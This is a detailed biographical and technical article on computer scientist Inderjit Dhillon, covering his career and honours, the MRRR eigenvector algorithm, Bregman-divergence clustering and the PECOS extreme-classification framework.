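# Inderjit Dhillon: career and research, from numerical linear algebra at Berkeley to UT Austin and Google

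## Education, posts, honours and collaborators

Inderjit S. Dhillon is a computer scientist whose work began in numerical linear algebra and moved into machine learning. Since May 2025 he has been a vice president and Google Fellow at Google in Mountain View, California. He also holds the Gottesman Family Centennial Professorship at the University of Texas at Austin (UT Austin), where he directs the Center for Big Data Analytics.

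Numerical linear algebra is the study of how to compute with matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) quickly and accurately on machines that round numbers. Machine learning is the design of programs that find patterns in example data and use them to make predictions. The two fields overlap a good deal because many kinds of data can be written as matrices. A text collection becomes a matrix when each row stands for a document and each column for a word, and customers' film ratings can be arranged in the same way. Much of data analysis is therefore matrix computation at a very large scale. Hochbruck, Frommer and Lang write in *Special Volume on Applied Linear Algebra* that linear algebra is central to almost all numerical computing, and that most problems have extra structure which a solution method must exploit. Dhillon's faculty page at the University of Texas at Austin, *Inderjit Dhillon*,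 gives much the same aim for his research, which is to develop algorithms that respect the structure of a problem and still run on massive data sets.

### From Bombay to Berkeley and IBM

The fullest record of Dhillon's career is the curriculum vitae (CV) on his university site. He received a B.Tech. in computer science and engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology, Bombay, in April 1989, ranking second in a class of more than 300. His undergraduate thesis was on parallel hardware for sparse matrices, which consist mostly of zeros. One of his two advisers was Narendra Karmarkar, a Bell Labs mathematician known for the fast linear programming algorithm he published in 1984. In September 1989 Dhillon joined AT&T Bell Labs in Murray Hill, New Jersey, where he spent two years as a member of technical staff in the mathematical sciences centre.

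Dhillon entered the University of California, Berkeley in August 1991 and received his doctorate in computer science in May 1997, with minors in mathematics and theoretical computer science. His advisers were Beresford Parlett and James Demmel, both specialists in matrix computation. His thesis gave a faster way to compute eigenvectors, the vectors that a matrix only rescales, for one important class of matrices. It later earned an honourable mention for the Householder Award, which goes to the best dissertation in numerical linear algebra over a three-year period. As a student he also worked on ScaLAPACK, a library of linear algebra routines for computers with many processors, and co-wrote a 1996 paper on its design with Demmel, Jack Dongarra and others.

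After six months as a postdoctoral scholar at Berkeley, Dhillon moved to the IBM Almaden Research Center in San Jose, where he worked from November 1997 to August 1999. Up to 1998, nearly all his publications concerned eigenvalues and rounding error. In 2001 he and Dharmendra Modha of IBM published a method for sorting large text collections into groups, and from then on he published papers on data as well as matrices.

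### UT Austin and the years in industry

Dhillon joined the UT Austin computer science faculty as an assistant professor in September 1999. He became an associate professor in September 2005 and a full professor, in computer science and mathematics, in September 2009. His teaching shifted along with his research, from the graduate course in numerical linear algebra in his first term to one on large-scale data mining by the following spring. He spent the autumn of 2007 as a senior research fellow at the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics (IPAM) at UCLA, in a programme that IPAM (2014) lists as "Search Engines".

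His industry posts began in January 2016, when he became a principal member of research staff at Voleon Capital Management, a Berkeley investment firm that uses machine learning to trade. After thirteen months he left for Amazon, where he started as an Amazon Fellow at A9, the company's search subsidiary. He became head of the Amazon Research Lab in Berkeley in June 2018 and a vice president and distinguished scientist in September 2020. His group built machine-learning systems for Amazon's product search. In December 2021 he joined Google as a distinguished scientist and area tech lead, and he took his present title in May 2025. He now lists large language models and the training of Gemini, Google's family of such models, first among his research interests. He still seems to hold the Google post in December 2026, since his CV includes conference duties for 2026 and 2027 but no later employer,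 and no news of a move has been found.

He kept his chair at UT Austin throughout, though the terms are less clear. The university's *Inderjit S. Dhillon's Brief Biography* still describes him as on leave and as a distinguished scientist at Google, the title he held until spring 2025. The biography includes a fellowship from 2022, so it dates from that year or later, and it evidently predates his promotion. His CV lists him as the instructor of the graduate machine learning course in spring 2023 and spring 2025, while he was employed at Google, and names four current doctoral students. Both accounts may be accurate, since a professor on leave can still teach a course. He has certainly taught much less than before. The CV shows three courses since he first went to Voleon, as many as he taught in the calendar year 2012 alone.

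### The Center for Big Data Analytics

The Center for Big Data Analytics is part of the Oden Institute for Computational Engineering and Sciences, which was called ICES until recently. Dhillon has been a member of the institute since 1999. The centre studies data that standard statistical software cannot handle, and distinguishes three kinds. "Big-p" data has very many features (p is the number of features), as when a biologist measures twenty thousand genes in a few hundred patients. "Big-n" data has very many examples. The third kind consists of objects such as rankings, strings of text or networks, which have no natural form as a list of numbers. The centre's computer scientists, applied mathematicians and statisticians work on applications that include network analysis and cancer genomics.

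It is unclear who founded the centre or when, since its own description gives neither a name nor a date. When the Oden Institute reported Dhillon's election as an IEEE fellow at the end of 2013, it listed his affiliations with three other UT Austin units but not with the centre. A Georgia Tech talk notice calls him the centre's director and a fellow of the IEEE and SIAM, but does not mention his ACM fellowship, so it probably dates from 2014 or very early 2015. Brent Winkelman's announcement of the ACM fellowship for the computer science department also calls him director. The centre therefore probably existed by 2014. Dhillon may well have started it, but the sources call him only its director.

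In one project from this period, Dhillon and Edward Marcotte, a UT Austin biologist, treated genes and diseases as members of a network and predicted missing links between them with methods that social media sites use to suggest friends. They and their colleagues published the results in 2013. In January 2016, the month he started at Voleon, Dhillon received a National Science Foundation grant for more general tools. According to the Oden Institute's *NSF Awards $1.2 million to Dhillon for Big Data Machine Learning* (2016), the grant was to run for four years and pay for methods that handle data too large for a single computer's memory.

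The centre's public pages have since become outdated. The Center for Big Data Analytics' *People* page lists four graduate students, three of whom finished their doctorates under Dhillon between 2020 and 2025. The centre's list of his publications has three papers for 2020 to 2022, while his CV has about two dozen. Much of his research in those years came out of Amazon, so the gap is a poor measure of how active he was, but it does suggest that most of his work no longer happened at the centre.

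### Fellowships and prizes

Five professional societies have made Dhillon a fellow. Three of the fellowships are from the class of 2014, although the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) elected him in November 2013, going by the date in the University of Texas at Austin's news page *Inderjit Dhillon*. The IEEE makes fewer than one in a thousand of its voting members fellows each year.

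| Society | Year | Citation |
|---|---|---|
| Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) | 2014 | "contributions to large-scale data analysis and computational mathematics" |
| Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics (SIAM) | 2014 | "contributions to numerical linear algebra, data analysis, and machine learning" |
| Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) | 2014 | "contributions to large-scale data analysis, machine learning and computational mathematics" |
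| American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) | 2016 | "contributions to large-scale data analysis and computational mathematics" |
| Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) | 2022 | "significant contributions to machine learning and large-scale data analysis" |

All five citations mention data analysis. Only SIAM's names numerical linear algebra, and the AAAI's, the latest, leaves out mathematics altogether.

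His best-known award for the early work is the SIAM Linear Algebra Prize, which he won in 2006, though some accounts say 2011. Norman (2006), in *Dhillon receives SIAG/LA Prize*, reported that Dhillon shared it with Parlett for their paper "Orthogonal Eigenvectors and Relative Gaps", and that it was presented on 25 July 2006 at a conference at the University of Düsseldorf. SIAM's specialists in linear algebra award the prize for the most outstanding paper of the preceding three calendar years, and in their citation they praised the paper's "beautiful analysis and exposition".

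The later date probably comes from a mix-up with another SIAM award. In 2011 Dhillon shared the society's Outstanding Paper Prize with Justin Brickell, Suvrit Sra and Joel Tropp for "The Metric Nearness Problem" (ceremony programme, SIAM, *2011 Prizes and Awards Luncheon*, 2011). The paper is about correcting inconsistent measurements of how dissimilar the items in a set are. For example, A may be close to B, and B to C, yet A is supposedly very far from C. The problem is to change the measurements as little as possible so that they behave like true distances, meaning that the distance between two items is never longer than the route through a third. Two other papers won the prize that year, including the proof by Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou that Nash equilibria are hard to compute.

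The other honours Dhillon lists include a National Science Foundation CAREER award for 2001 to 2006 and several best-paper awards, including one in 2004 for his work on clustering. A paper he wrote with Romain Lopez and Michael Jordan was runner-up for best paper at the AAAI conference in 2021. He reports more than 57,000 citations and an h-index of 102, meaning that 102 of his papers have at least 102 citations each.

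His professional service still covers both of his fields. He was an action editor of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* from 2008 to 2024 and general chair of MLSys 2020, a conference on machine learning and systems. As a senior area chair, he helped oversee the review of submissions for the 2026 editions of ICML and ICLR, two of the largest machine learning conferences. He is also on the organising committee of SIAM's 2027 conference on applied linear algebra.

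### Students and collaborators

Dhillon lists 23 former doctoral students, from Joel Tropp (2004) to Luwen Huang (2025). According to the posts he gives, nine went on to university positions and another nine work for Google or Amazon, where Dhillon himself has spent most of the past decade. Tropp is a professor at Caltech. Dhillon lists Suvrit Sra (2007) as an associate professor at MIT and Brian Kulis (2008) as an associate professor at Boston University. Prateek Jain (2009) is a principal research scientist at Google DeepMind in Bangalore.

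Three of these four, Kulis, Jain and Sra, worked as students on "Information-Theoretic Metric Learning" (2007) with Dhillon and Jason Davis, another of his doctoral students. The paper presents a method for learning a distance measure from example pairs that should count as similar or dissimilar. It won a best-paper award at that year's ICML, and the University of Texas at Austin lists it among Dhillon's selected publications.

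Many of the students have continued to work with Dhillon. Hsiang-Fu Yu (2016), now a principal applied scientist at Amazon, co-wrote much of the product search research that Dhillon led there. Si Si, who also graduated in 2016, is a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind and has written several papers on language models with Dhillon since he moved to Google. Jain has been a co-author in both periods.

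The longest and most productive of these partnerships is with Cho-Jui Hsieh, who completed his doctorate in 2015 and is now an associate professor at UCLA. Their first joint papers date from 2011. One of them introduced an algorithm, which they later named QUIC, that uses measurements of many variables to estimate which pairs are directly related after accounting for all the others. It produces a matrix with a row and a column for every variable. If the data follow a normal distribution, a zero in the matrix means that two variables have no direct link. With a million variables, the matrix has a trillion entries, too many for an ordinary computer to hold in memory. In 2013, Hsieh, Dhillon and three colleagues presented a version of the algorithm that could handle a problem of that size.

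A second line of joint work was on recommendation, which means predicting the missing entries in a huge table of customers and products from the few ratings customers have given. In 2012 Yu, Hsieh, Si and Dhillon won the best-paper award at the IEEE data mining conference for a parallel method. NOMAD, which Yu, Hsieh and Dhillon published with Hyokun Yun and S.V.N. Vishwanathan in 2014, spreads the job over many machines. Each machine keeps the data for its own share of the customers, and the machines pass the numbers describing each product among themselves. Only the machine holding a product's numbers can change them, so machines don't overwrite each other's work or have to wait for the rest.

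Hsieh and Dhillon kept collaborating after Hsieh moved to California, working on the robustness of neural networks in 2018 and on compressing language models in 2021. In 2025 they published three more conference papers together, two of them with Si, and Dhillon lists another two from that year as in progress.

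## Computing accurate eigenvectors quickly

Dhillon's doctoral thesis is about finding all the eigenvectors of a matrix quickly and accurately. An eigenvector of a matrix A is a nonzero vector v with Av = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. Chemists compute eigenvalues to find the energy states of a molecule, and engineers compute them to find the frequencies at which a bridge vibrates. Many of these matrices are symmetric, meaning that the entry in row i and column j equals the entry in row j and column i. A symmetric n-by-n matrix has a set of n eigenvectors that are mutually orthogonal (at right angles), so the dot product of any two is zero. Users expect computed eigenvectors to be orthogonal too, up to the machine's rounding error ε, which is about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in standard double precision.

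Software usually starts by converting the full matrix A into a tridiagonal matrix T, whose only nonzero entries lie on the main diagonal and the two diagonals beside it. The conversion is a rotation of the coordinates, so T has the same eigenvalues as A, and undoing the rotation turns T's eigenvectors into A's. Converting A to T takes about 4n³/3 multiplications and additions, and converting the eigenvectors back takes about 2n³, but both steps run efficiently on modern hardware. The tridiagonal stage in between was often the bottleneck. Writing down n vectors of n entries takes n² steps, yet all practical software needed order n³ in the worst case. Dhillon (1997), in *A New O(n2) Algorithm for the Symmetric Tridiagonal Eigenvalue/Eigenvector Problem*, set out to reach n² and to compute each vector independently, so that many processors could share the work.

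### Why inverse iteration struggled

Inverse iteration already came close to this goal in easy cases. Given a computed eigenvalue λ̂, it takes a starting vector b and solves (T − λ̂I)x = b, where I is the identity matrix. This multiplies the part of b along each eigenvector by 1/(λᵢ − λ̂), where λᵢ is that eigenvector's eigenvalue. The factor is very large for the eigenvalue nearest λ̂, so x points almost exactly along the wanted eigenvector. For a tridiagonal matrix, this takes only order n operations per vector.

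When two eigenvalues nearly coincide, inverse iteration greatly amplifies the components along both eigenvectors, so the computed vector is a mixture of the two. Two such mixtures need not be orthogonal. The usual fix was the Gram–Schmidt process, which subtracts from each new vector its components along the vectors already found. For k close eigenvalues of an n × n matrix, this takes on the order of nk² operations, or n³ when most of the eigenvalues form one cluster.

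LAPACK, the standard library for such computations, applied Gram–Schmidt whenever two eigenvalues differed by less than a thousandth of the matrix's norm (a measure of its magnitude). Bientinesi, Dhillon and van de Geijn pointed out in *A Parallel Eigensolver for Dense Symmetric Matrices* (2003) that even equally spaced eigenvalues are that close once the matrix's order exceeds 1,000. The extra Gram–Schmidt work can slow the computation abruptly. In *Orthogonal Eigenvectors and Relative Gaps* (2004), which won the SIAM Linear Algebra Prize, Dhillon and Parlett reported that LAPACK's inverse iteration took 1.74 seconds on a matrix of order 500 with eigenvalues spread at random between 0 and 1, and 93 seconds on a similar matrix of order 1,000.

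A group of quantum chemists had reported the problem to LAPACK's maintainers in 1995. One of their matrices, from a model of the biphenyl molecule, had order 966, and LAPACK treated 931 of its eigenvalues as a single cluster. Gram–Schmidt took up nearly all the computing time.

The repair could also fail. In *Current Inverse Iteration Software can Fail*, Dhillon (1998) showed that both LAPACK and its predecessor EISPACK could return wrong answers. His thesis works through a 3-by-3 matrix with eigenvalues near ε/2, ε and 1. A standard routine computed the two small ones as the same number, ε, so inverse iteration produced nearly the same vector twice. Subtracting one from the other left little except rounding error. The dot product of the two supposedly orthogonal vectors was 0.045 in EISPACK and 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ in LAPACK, but should have been around 10⁻¹⁶. LAPACK also had a worse fault. When Dhillon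 deliberately supplied 2 as an eigenvalue of this matrix, the routine returned a vector nowhere near any eigenvector and gave no warning.

### How MRRR works

MRRR ("multiple relatively robust representations") is a form of inverse iteration that does without Gram–Schmidt. It builds on a classical bound for the error in a computed eigenvector z of length 1:

sin(angle between z and the true eigenvector) ≤ ‖Tz − λ̂z‖ / gap(λ̂)

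The numerator, called the residual, measures how far z and λ̂ are from satisfying the eigenvalue equation. The gap is the absolute distance from λ̂ to the nearest other eigenvalue. Ordinary methods achieve a residual of about nε times the norm of T, so the bound is useful only when the gap is a sizable fraction of that norm. Dhillon and Parlett aimed for a residual of about nε|λ̂|, which is far smaller when λ̂ is small. The error is then a modest multiple of nε divided by the *relative* gap, gap(λ̂)/|λ̂|. Eigenvalues of 10⁻⁵⁰ and 10⁻⁵¹, for example, have a tiny absolute gap but a large relative one. Vectors this accurate need no separate orthogonalization, because the true eigenvectors are orthogonal and each computed vector is within a tiny angle of the true one.

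The entries of T are usually a poor basis for such accuracy. Dhillon and Parlett give a 3-by-3 example in which changing the off-diagonal entries by one part in 10¹⁶ changes the smallest eigenvalues by about one part in 10⁸, which destroys half their digits. MRRR therefore subtracts a number σ, the shift, from every diagonal entry and factorises the result:

T − σI = LDLᵀ

Here D is diagonal, L has ones on its diagonal and one line of entries just below, and Lᵀ is the transpose of L. The factorisation is *relatively robust* for an eigenvalue λ if relative changes of at most ξ in the entries of L and D change λ by no more than a modest multiple of nξ|λ|, and turn its eigenvector by no more than a modest multiple of nξ divided by the relative gap. If σ lies below all the eigenvalues of T, then LDLᵀ has only positive eigenvalues and is relatively robust for all of them. For this reason, MRRR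 starts from a shift at one end of the spectrum. It then computes the eigenvalues of LDLᵀ to nearly full relative accuracy.

The next step is to find the eigenvector for each eigenvalue whose relative gap exceeds a threshold, usually 10⁻³. In exact arithmetic, one of the n equations in (LDLᵀ − λI)z = 0 is redundant, so one could set one entry of z to 1, drop an equation and solve the rest. The British numerical analyst James Wilkinson had realised that the equation to drop is the one matching the eigenvector's largest entry, but saw no way to find that entry before computing the vector. A *twisted factorisation* solves this problem. It eliminates entries from the top row downwards and from the bottom row upwards until the two sweeps meet at row k, leaving a single number γₖ there. This number satisfies

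1/γₖ = Σᵢ vᵢ(k)² / (λᵢ − λ̂)

where vᵢ(k) is the kth entry of the ith eigenvector. When λ̂ is very close to one eigenvalue, that eigenvalue's term dominates the sum, so the smallest |γₖ| marks the largest entry of the wanted vector. Two sweeps give all n values of γₖ at a cost of order n. MRRR sets the chosen entry to 1 and fills in the others outwards by multiplication alone, which avoids the loss of digits that comes from subtracting nearly equal numbers. S. K. Godunov and K. V. Fernando had independently discovered how to locate the largest entry in this way, and Parlett and Dhillon (1997) developed Fernando's version.

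Eigenvalues with small relative gaps need a new shift. For example, the eigenvalues 1 and 1 + 10⁻⁸ have a relative gap of only 10⁻⁸. Subtracting 1 − 10⁻⁸ from both leaves 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁸, whose relative gap is 1. The eigenvectors stay the same, because Tv = λv implies (T − σI)v = (λ − σ)v.

The shift helps only if the new factors determine the small eigenvalues accurately. An error of 10⁻¹⁶ is harmless in an eigenvalue near 1, but in an eigenvalue of 10⁻⁸ it amounts to one part in 10⁸, which cancels the advantage of the larger relative gap. MRRR therefore needs new factors that are relatively robust for the eigenvalues in the cluster, and it recomputes those eigenvalues from the new factors rather than subtracting the shift from the old values. The thesis gives a similar example, a 4-by-4 matrix with two eigenvalues near 1 that differ by about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. The two computed eigenvectors have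 a dot product of about 10⁻⁸ without a new shift and 2ε after a shift of 1.

Robustness is harder to guarantee here because a shift near the cluster usually leaves some eigenvalues negative and others positive. A common warning sign is an entry in the factors much larger than those of the original matrix, although such factors can still be usable. In another of Dhillon's examples, D contained an entry of about −4.5 × 10⁷ when T had no entry much above 1. The factors still gave accurate vectors for the two clustered eigenvalues, but they were useless for the other two, which required a different factorisation.

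If some eigenvalues in a cluster are still too close together after one shift, MRRR shifts again. The computation forms a tree, with the initial factorisation at the root, a new factorisation for each cluster, and a single eigenvector at the end of each branch. For Wilkinson's well-known 21-by-21 test matrix, nine eigenvectors come directly from the root and the other twelve come from six new factorisations, one for each close pair of eigenvalues.

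In 1997 Dhillon had extensive tests of the clustered case but no proof. Dhillon and Parlett gave one in *Multiple representations to compute orthogonal eigenvectors of symmetric tridiagonal matrices* (2004). The proof covers any matrix for which every factorisation in the tree meets stated conditions, including relative robustness, and its error bound grows with the depth of the tree. Finding k eigenvectors of an n-by-n matrix takes order nk operations.

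### Measured speed

The timings below, in seconds, come from *Orthogonal Eigenvectors and Relative Gaps*. The first competing method is inverse iteration. The second, the QR algorithm, applies rotations until T becomes diagonal, and always takes order n³ time to find the eigenvectors. The third, divide and conquer, splits T into halves, solves each half and combines the results.

| Matrix | Order | Inverse iteration | QR | Divide and conquer | New method |
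|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biphenyl | 966 | 77.6 | 74.0 | 7.66 | 1.33 |
| Random eigenvalues between 0 and 1 | 2,000 | 839.5 | 648.2 | 159.3 | 4.57 |
| Eigenvalues ε, 2ε, 3ε, …, and 1 | 500 | 7.81 | 7.46 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Eigenvalues ε, 2ε, 3ε, …, and 1 | 2,000 | 839.5 | 913.7 | 6.03 | 4.50 |

Dhillon and Parlett chose matrices that favour their method, with small absolute gaps but large relative gaps between eigenvalues, so these runs needed no new shifts. Even so, divide and conquer was faster on the third matrix and nearly as fast on the fourth. It does much less work when many eigenvectors of the two half-size problems can be reused for the full matrix, as often happens with clustered eigenvalues.

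For large problems on many processors, Bientinesi and colleagues built the first parallel version of MRRR, published in a journal in 2005. For a matrix of order 15,000 on 16 processors, the tridiagonal stage took 22.2 seconds with MRRR, 92.4 with divide and conquer, and 2,054 with QR. At order 32,000, the MRRR stage took 118 seconds, about five times as long, while the initial conversion to tridiagonal form took nine times as long. These increases fit the expected growth of n² for MRRR and n³ for the conversion. The existing parallel divide-and-conquer code could not run the larger problem on 16 processors because it needed extra memory of order n². On 256 processors, the new program solved a full problem of order 128,000 in 8 hours and 24 minutes.

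### Failures on glued matrices

In 2003 Christof Vömel came to Berkeley to help improve the LAPACK version of MRRR, and found matrices on which it failed. In *Glued Matrices and the MRRR Algorithm* (2005), Dhillon, Parlett and Vömel traced the failures to an assumption that a close enough shift will always separate at least one eigenvalue from its cluster. This is true in exact arithmetic, because a tridiagonal matrix with no zeros beside its diagonal never has two equal eigenvalues. In practice, rounding errors usually help too, by pushing nearly equal eigenvalues apart.

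A glued matrix defeats both mechanisms. It is made of several copies of one tridiagonal matrix, placed corner to corner and joined by small entries, the "glue". How far the glue separates the copies' eigenvalues depends on the size of the corresponding eigenvectors' entries at the joins. Where those entries are tiny, the eigenvalues can agree to hundreds of decimal places, according to *The Spectrum of a Glued Matrix* (2009). In one test with five copies of a 201-by-201 matrix, MRRR kept shifting closer to a cluster of five eigenvalues but had still not split it 21 levels down the tree, where the shifted values were around 10⁻³¹², near the smallest numbers the machine can represent.

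Dhillon and colleagues considered several remedies and chose small random perturbations, which act as artificial rounding errors and break up the exact repetition. The method still takes on the order of n² operations.

### Use in LAPACK and standing among its rivals

MRRR entered LAPACK in version 3.0 as a routine named STEGR. One of the method's main attractions was that it could compute a chosen subset of the eigenvectors with little work. *Computations of Eigenpair Subsets with the MRRR Algorithm*, by Marques, Parlett and Vömel, noted that the first version of STEGR could not do this. The next version could, and *The Design and Implementation of the MRRR Algorithm*, by Dhillon, Parlett and Vömel (2006), documented its design. For full symmetric matrices, LAPACK includes SYEVR, which is based on MRRR, and SYEVD, which is based on divide and conquer.

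Four years later Petschow and Bientinesi (2010) described MRRR as one of the fastest algorithms available and the first stable one to find k eigenvectors in order nk operations. In the dissertation *MRRR-based Eigensolvers for Multi-core Processors and Supercomputers* (2014), Petschow recalled that specialists had hailed MRRR as a breakthrough and expected it to make the other methods obsolete, but that this had not happened after some 15 years. That assessment is now almost thirteen years old, so it is weak evidence about relative speeds on today's hardware.

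The older methods may have survived partly because MRRR speeds up only a small part of the whole computation. In the parallel run on a matrix of order 15,000, converting to and from tridiagonal form took 706 seconds, while using MRRR instead of divide and conquer saved 70 seconds, or about 9 per cent of the total. MRRR's advantage is clearer when memory is short or when a user needs only some of the eigenvectors, since divide and conquer does not adapt naturally to subsets.

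## Clustering with Bregman divergences and classification with millions of labels

While finishing his work on eigenvectors, Dhillon also studied clustering, which means dividing data into groups of similar items without being given the groups in advance. In k-means, the standard method, the user chooses the number of clusters, k, and then picks k starting points called centres, often at random. The algorithm assigns each data point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The goal is a small loss, meaning the total squared distance from the points to their centres.

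Clustering by squared distance works poorly for some data, and several fields had developed their own variants. Speech engineers had one for sound spectra, and in 2003 Dhillon and co-authors published another for probability distributions, such as the word frequencies of documents. *Clustering with Bregman Divergences* (Banerjee, Merugu and colleagues, 2005) showed that all these variants are the same algorithm. Dhillon was the third of the paper's four authors.

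A Bregman divergence is a measure of how far one point is from another, built from a strictly convex function φ (one whose graph curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl):

D(x, y) = φ(x) − φ(y) − ⟨x − y, ∇φ(y)⟩

Here ∇φ(y) is the slope of φ at y, and the angle brackets stand for the dot product. For a function of one variable, D(x, y) is the height of the graph at x above the tangent drawn at y. It is never negative, and it is zero only when x = y. D(x, y) and D(y, x) usually differ, so it isn't a distance in the strict sense.

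With φ(x) = x², the formula gives x² − y² − 2y(x − y), which simplifies to the squared distance (x − y)². For probability distributions p and q, φ(p) = Σ pⱼ log pⱼ gives the relative entropy Σ pⱼ log(pⱼ/qⱼ), the extra message length needed to encode data from p with a code designed for q.

### Why the mean is always the best centre

Suppose n points x₁, …, xₙ have the mean μ, and someone proposes another centre s. When one total loss is subtracted from the other, the terms φ(xᵢ) cancel. The slope terms at μ add up to zero, because deviations from a mean always do. What remains is

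Σ D(xᵢ, s) − Σ D(xᵢ, μ) = n D(μ, s)

The right-hand side is positive unless s = μ, so the mean has the lowest loss for any φ. Banerjee and colleagues call this surprising because D(x, s) need not be convex in s.

For the points 1, 3 and 8, we can compare a centre at the mean, 4, with one at the median, 3. With φ(x) = x ln x, the Bregman divergence of a point x from a centre y is x ln(x/y) − (x − y).

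| Measure | Total loss, centre 4 | Total loss, centre 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 26 | 29 |
| Divergence from x ln x | 3.30 | 3.75 |
| Absolute distance | 8 | 7 |

The differences in the first two rows are 3 × D(4, 3), which matches the identity. Absolute distance is not a Bregman divergence, and its best centre is the median. A companion paper proved the converse, that among smooth measures of loss, only Bregman divergences always make the mean the best centre. The order of the arguments matters, because the result holds when the centre is the second argument.

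The k-means steps never increase the loss for any Bregman divergence. Each point is reassigned to a centre at least as close as its old one, and moving a centre to the mean of its points cannot increase their total divergence from it. Since there are finitely many ways to group the points, the algorithm must stop. Each round takes time proportional to the number of points times the number of clusters, as in ordinary k-means.

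### Choosing a divergence

The choice of φ amounts to an assumption about how the data vary around each centre. Many standard probability distributions, including the normal, the Poisson and the Bernoulli, belong to what statisticians call exponential families. Banerjee and colleagues proved that every regular exponential family has exactly one matching Bregman divergence, with

p(x) = b(x) exp(−D(x, μ))

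where μ is the distribution's mean and b(x) does not depend on μ. Making the data as probable as possible is then the same as making the total divergence as small as possible. Squared distance matches a normal distribution with fixed variance. The divergence from x ln x matches the Poisson distribution, which describes counts. With a centre of 3, a count of 1 has a divergence of 0.90, whereas a count of 101 has a divergence of only 0.02 from a centre of 103. Squared distance treats both gaps as 4.

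Jürgen Forster and Manfred Warmuth had noted this correspondence in 2000, but did not prove it for every data point the distribution could produce. The result also explains an older method of soft clustering, in which each point belongs to every cluster with some probability. Statisticians had known since 1984 that the method's update step took little computation for exponential families. In terms of divergences, this is because the best centre is again a mean, now weighted by those probabilities.

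Bregman clustering has some of the same difficulties as k-means. It can stop at a grouping that is far from the best because neither step can improve it. Consider k-means with k = 2 on the corners of a rectangle 4 units wide and 1 unit high. If the starting centres are the midpoints of the two long sides, k-means pairs the corners along those sides and stops at once with a loss of 16. Pairing them along the short sides gives a loss of 1. To reduce this risk, people usually run the algorithm from several starting points.

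Minimizing the loss cannot determine the right number of clusters, because the loss falls to zero when every point is its own cluster. For every choice of φ, the boundary between two clusters is flat (a straight line in two dimensions), so the method cannot separate a ring of points from a group inside it.

### Half a million classifiers

At Amazon, Dhillon used clustering as one part of a system for extreme classification, the task of choosing the few relevant labels for an item from thousands to millions of possible labels. Examples include choosing categories for a Wikipedia page or matching a search query to products in a shop.

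The obvious method, one-versus-rest, trains a separate classifier for each label. Each classifier is a list of weights, one per word, and its score for a page is the weighted sum of the page's word counts. Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *PECOS*, estimated the training time and storage needed for a Wikipedia data set with about half a million labels and a vocabulary of 2.5 million words. At 50 seconds per classifier, training would take about 290 days on one processor. (They give 29 months because they multiplied by the 1.5 million documents instead of the number of labels.) The weights would fill 5 terabytes, and the system would have to compute half a million scores for every new page.

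Two methods that Dhillon worked on before he joined Amazon used no clustering. LEML, which he published with Hsiang-Fu Yu and others in 2013, assumed that a few underlying factors could account for all the labels. Yen, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *PD-Sparse*, dropped that assumption and relied instead on the fact that a classifier seriously confuses only a few labels with the correct ones. Their loss penalises an example only when its highest-scoring wrong label comes too close to its lowest-scoring right one, so most pairs of examples and labels have no effect on the solution. A further penalty on the size of the weights makes most of them exactly zero. The algorithm picks an example, adds its highest-scoring wrong label to a short list for that example, and adjusts only the weights of listed labels. On a Wikipedia data set with 320,338 labels, the lists averaged about 18 labels.

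On that data set, PD-Sparse's top-ranked label was correct for 89.3 per cent of test pages, against 78.3 per cent for FastXML, a tree-based method. Training took 35 hours, compared with 29 for FastXML and an estimated ten years or more for one-versus-rest logistic regression. The advantage was smaller on other kinds of data. On images from 1,000 classes, with each image described by 1,000 numbers, PD-Sparse reached 12.7 per cent accuracy and an ordinary one-versus-rest method 15.3 per cent.

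Yen and colleagues argued that a balanced tree that divides the labels well is hard to find, and that tree methods need several trees to match standard classifiers. Dhillon's group at Amazon later adopted trees anyway, and combined several of them.

### Searching a label tree

A label tree is a hierarchy of label groups that lets a classifier score only a small fraction of the labels. With a million labels and 100 branches at every node, the tree needs three levels. The classifier scores the 100 branches at the top and keeps the best 10. It then scores the 1,000 branches below those, again keeps the best 10, and scores the 1,000 labels they contain. This procedure, called beam search, computes 2,100 scores instead of a million.

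In *Multi-Output Prediction*, an invited talk at the 2020 ICML conference, Dhillon presented PECOS as an alternative to models whose prediction time grows in proportion to the number of possible outputs. PECOS is a three-stage framework that groups the labels, matches an item to a few groups, and ranks the labels in those groups. The journal version of the PECOS paper came out in 2022.

To group the labels, PECOS needs a vector for each one. This is commonly the sum of the word vectors of all training items with that label, scaled to length 1. Two product categories, for example, then count as similar if similar words describe their products. PECOS can divide these vectors into clusters with spherical k-means, then divide each cluster again, and so on down the tree.

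In 2001, Dhillon and Dharmendra Modha published spherical k-means, a method for grouping large text collections. It scales every document vector to length 1, assigns it to the cluster centre with which it makes the smallest angle, and scales each new centre to length 1 as well. Only the proportions of a document's words matter, so a long article and a short one on the same subject can land in the same cluster. Banerjee, Dhillon and colleagues (2005) derived the algorithm from a probability model for directions. PECOS applies spherical k-means to labels instead of documents, and one of its options for representing labels comes from Dhillon's method for clustering documents and words together.

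Grouping also helps with rare labels. In the Wikipedia data set, only 2.1 per cent of the labels have more than 100 training examples. After PECOS sorts them into 8,192 clusters, 99.4 per cent of the clusters do, which provides plenty of data for training the upper levels of the tree. It is less clear how much the quality of the grouping matters. On a data set with 3,956 legal labels, using random clusters lowered precision from about 82 to 79 per cent. Yu and colleagues call this drop significant, but random clusters still preserved most of the precision on that small problem. They did not report the same test on the larger data sets.

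Dhillon did not invent label trees. XR-Linear, the simplest version of PECOS, uses a linear classifier at every node, and an earlier system, Parabel, is a special case of it. The two are about equally accurate, but XR-Linear is much faster when queries arrive one at a time, as they do in a search engine. With 2.8 million labels, it takes 0.6 milliseconds per item, compared with 45 for Parabel, mainly because it stores the weights in a way that skips the zeros.

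### Adding neural networks

A linear classifier uses only information about which words a text contains. Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, also use word order and context, but they are hard to use with a very large set of labels. Chang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Taming Pretrained Transformers for Extreme Multi-label Text Classification*, calculated that with a million labels the final layer alone would have about a billion weights, nearly three times as many as the rest of the network. A graphics processor with 12 gigabytes of memory could not complete a training step on even one example.

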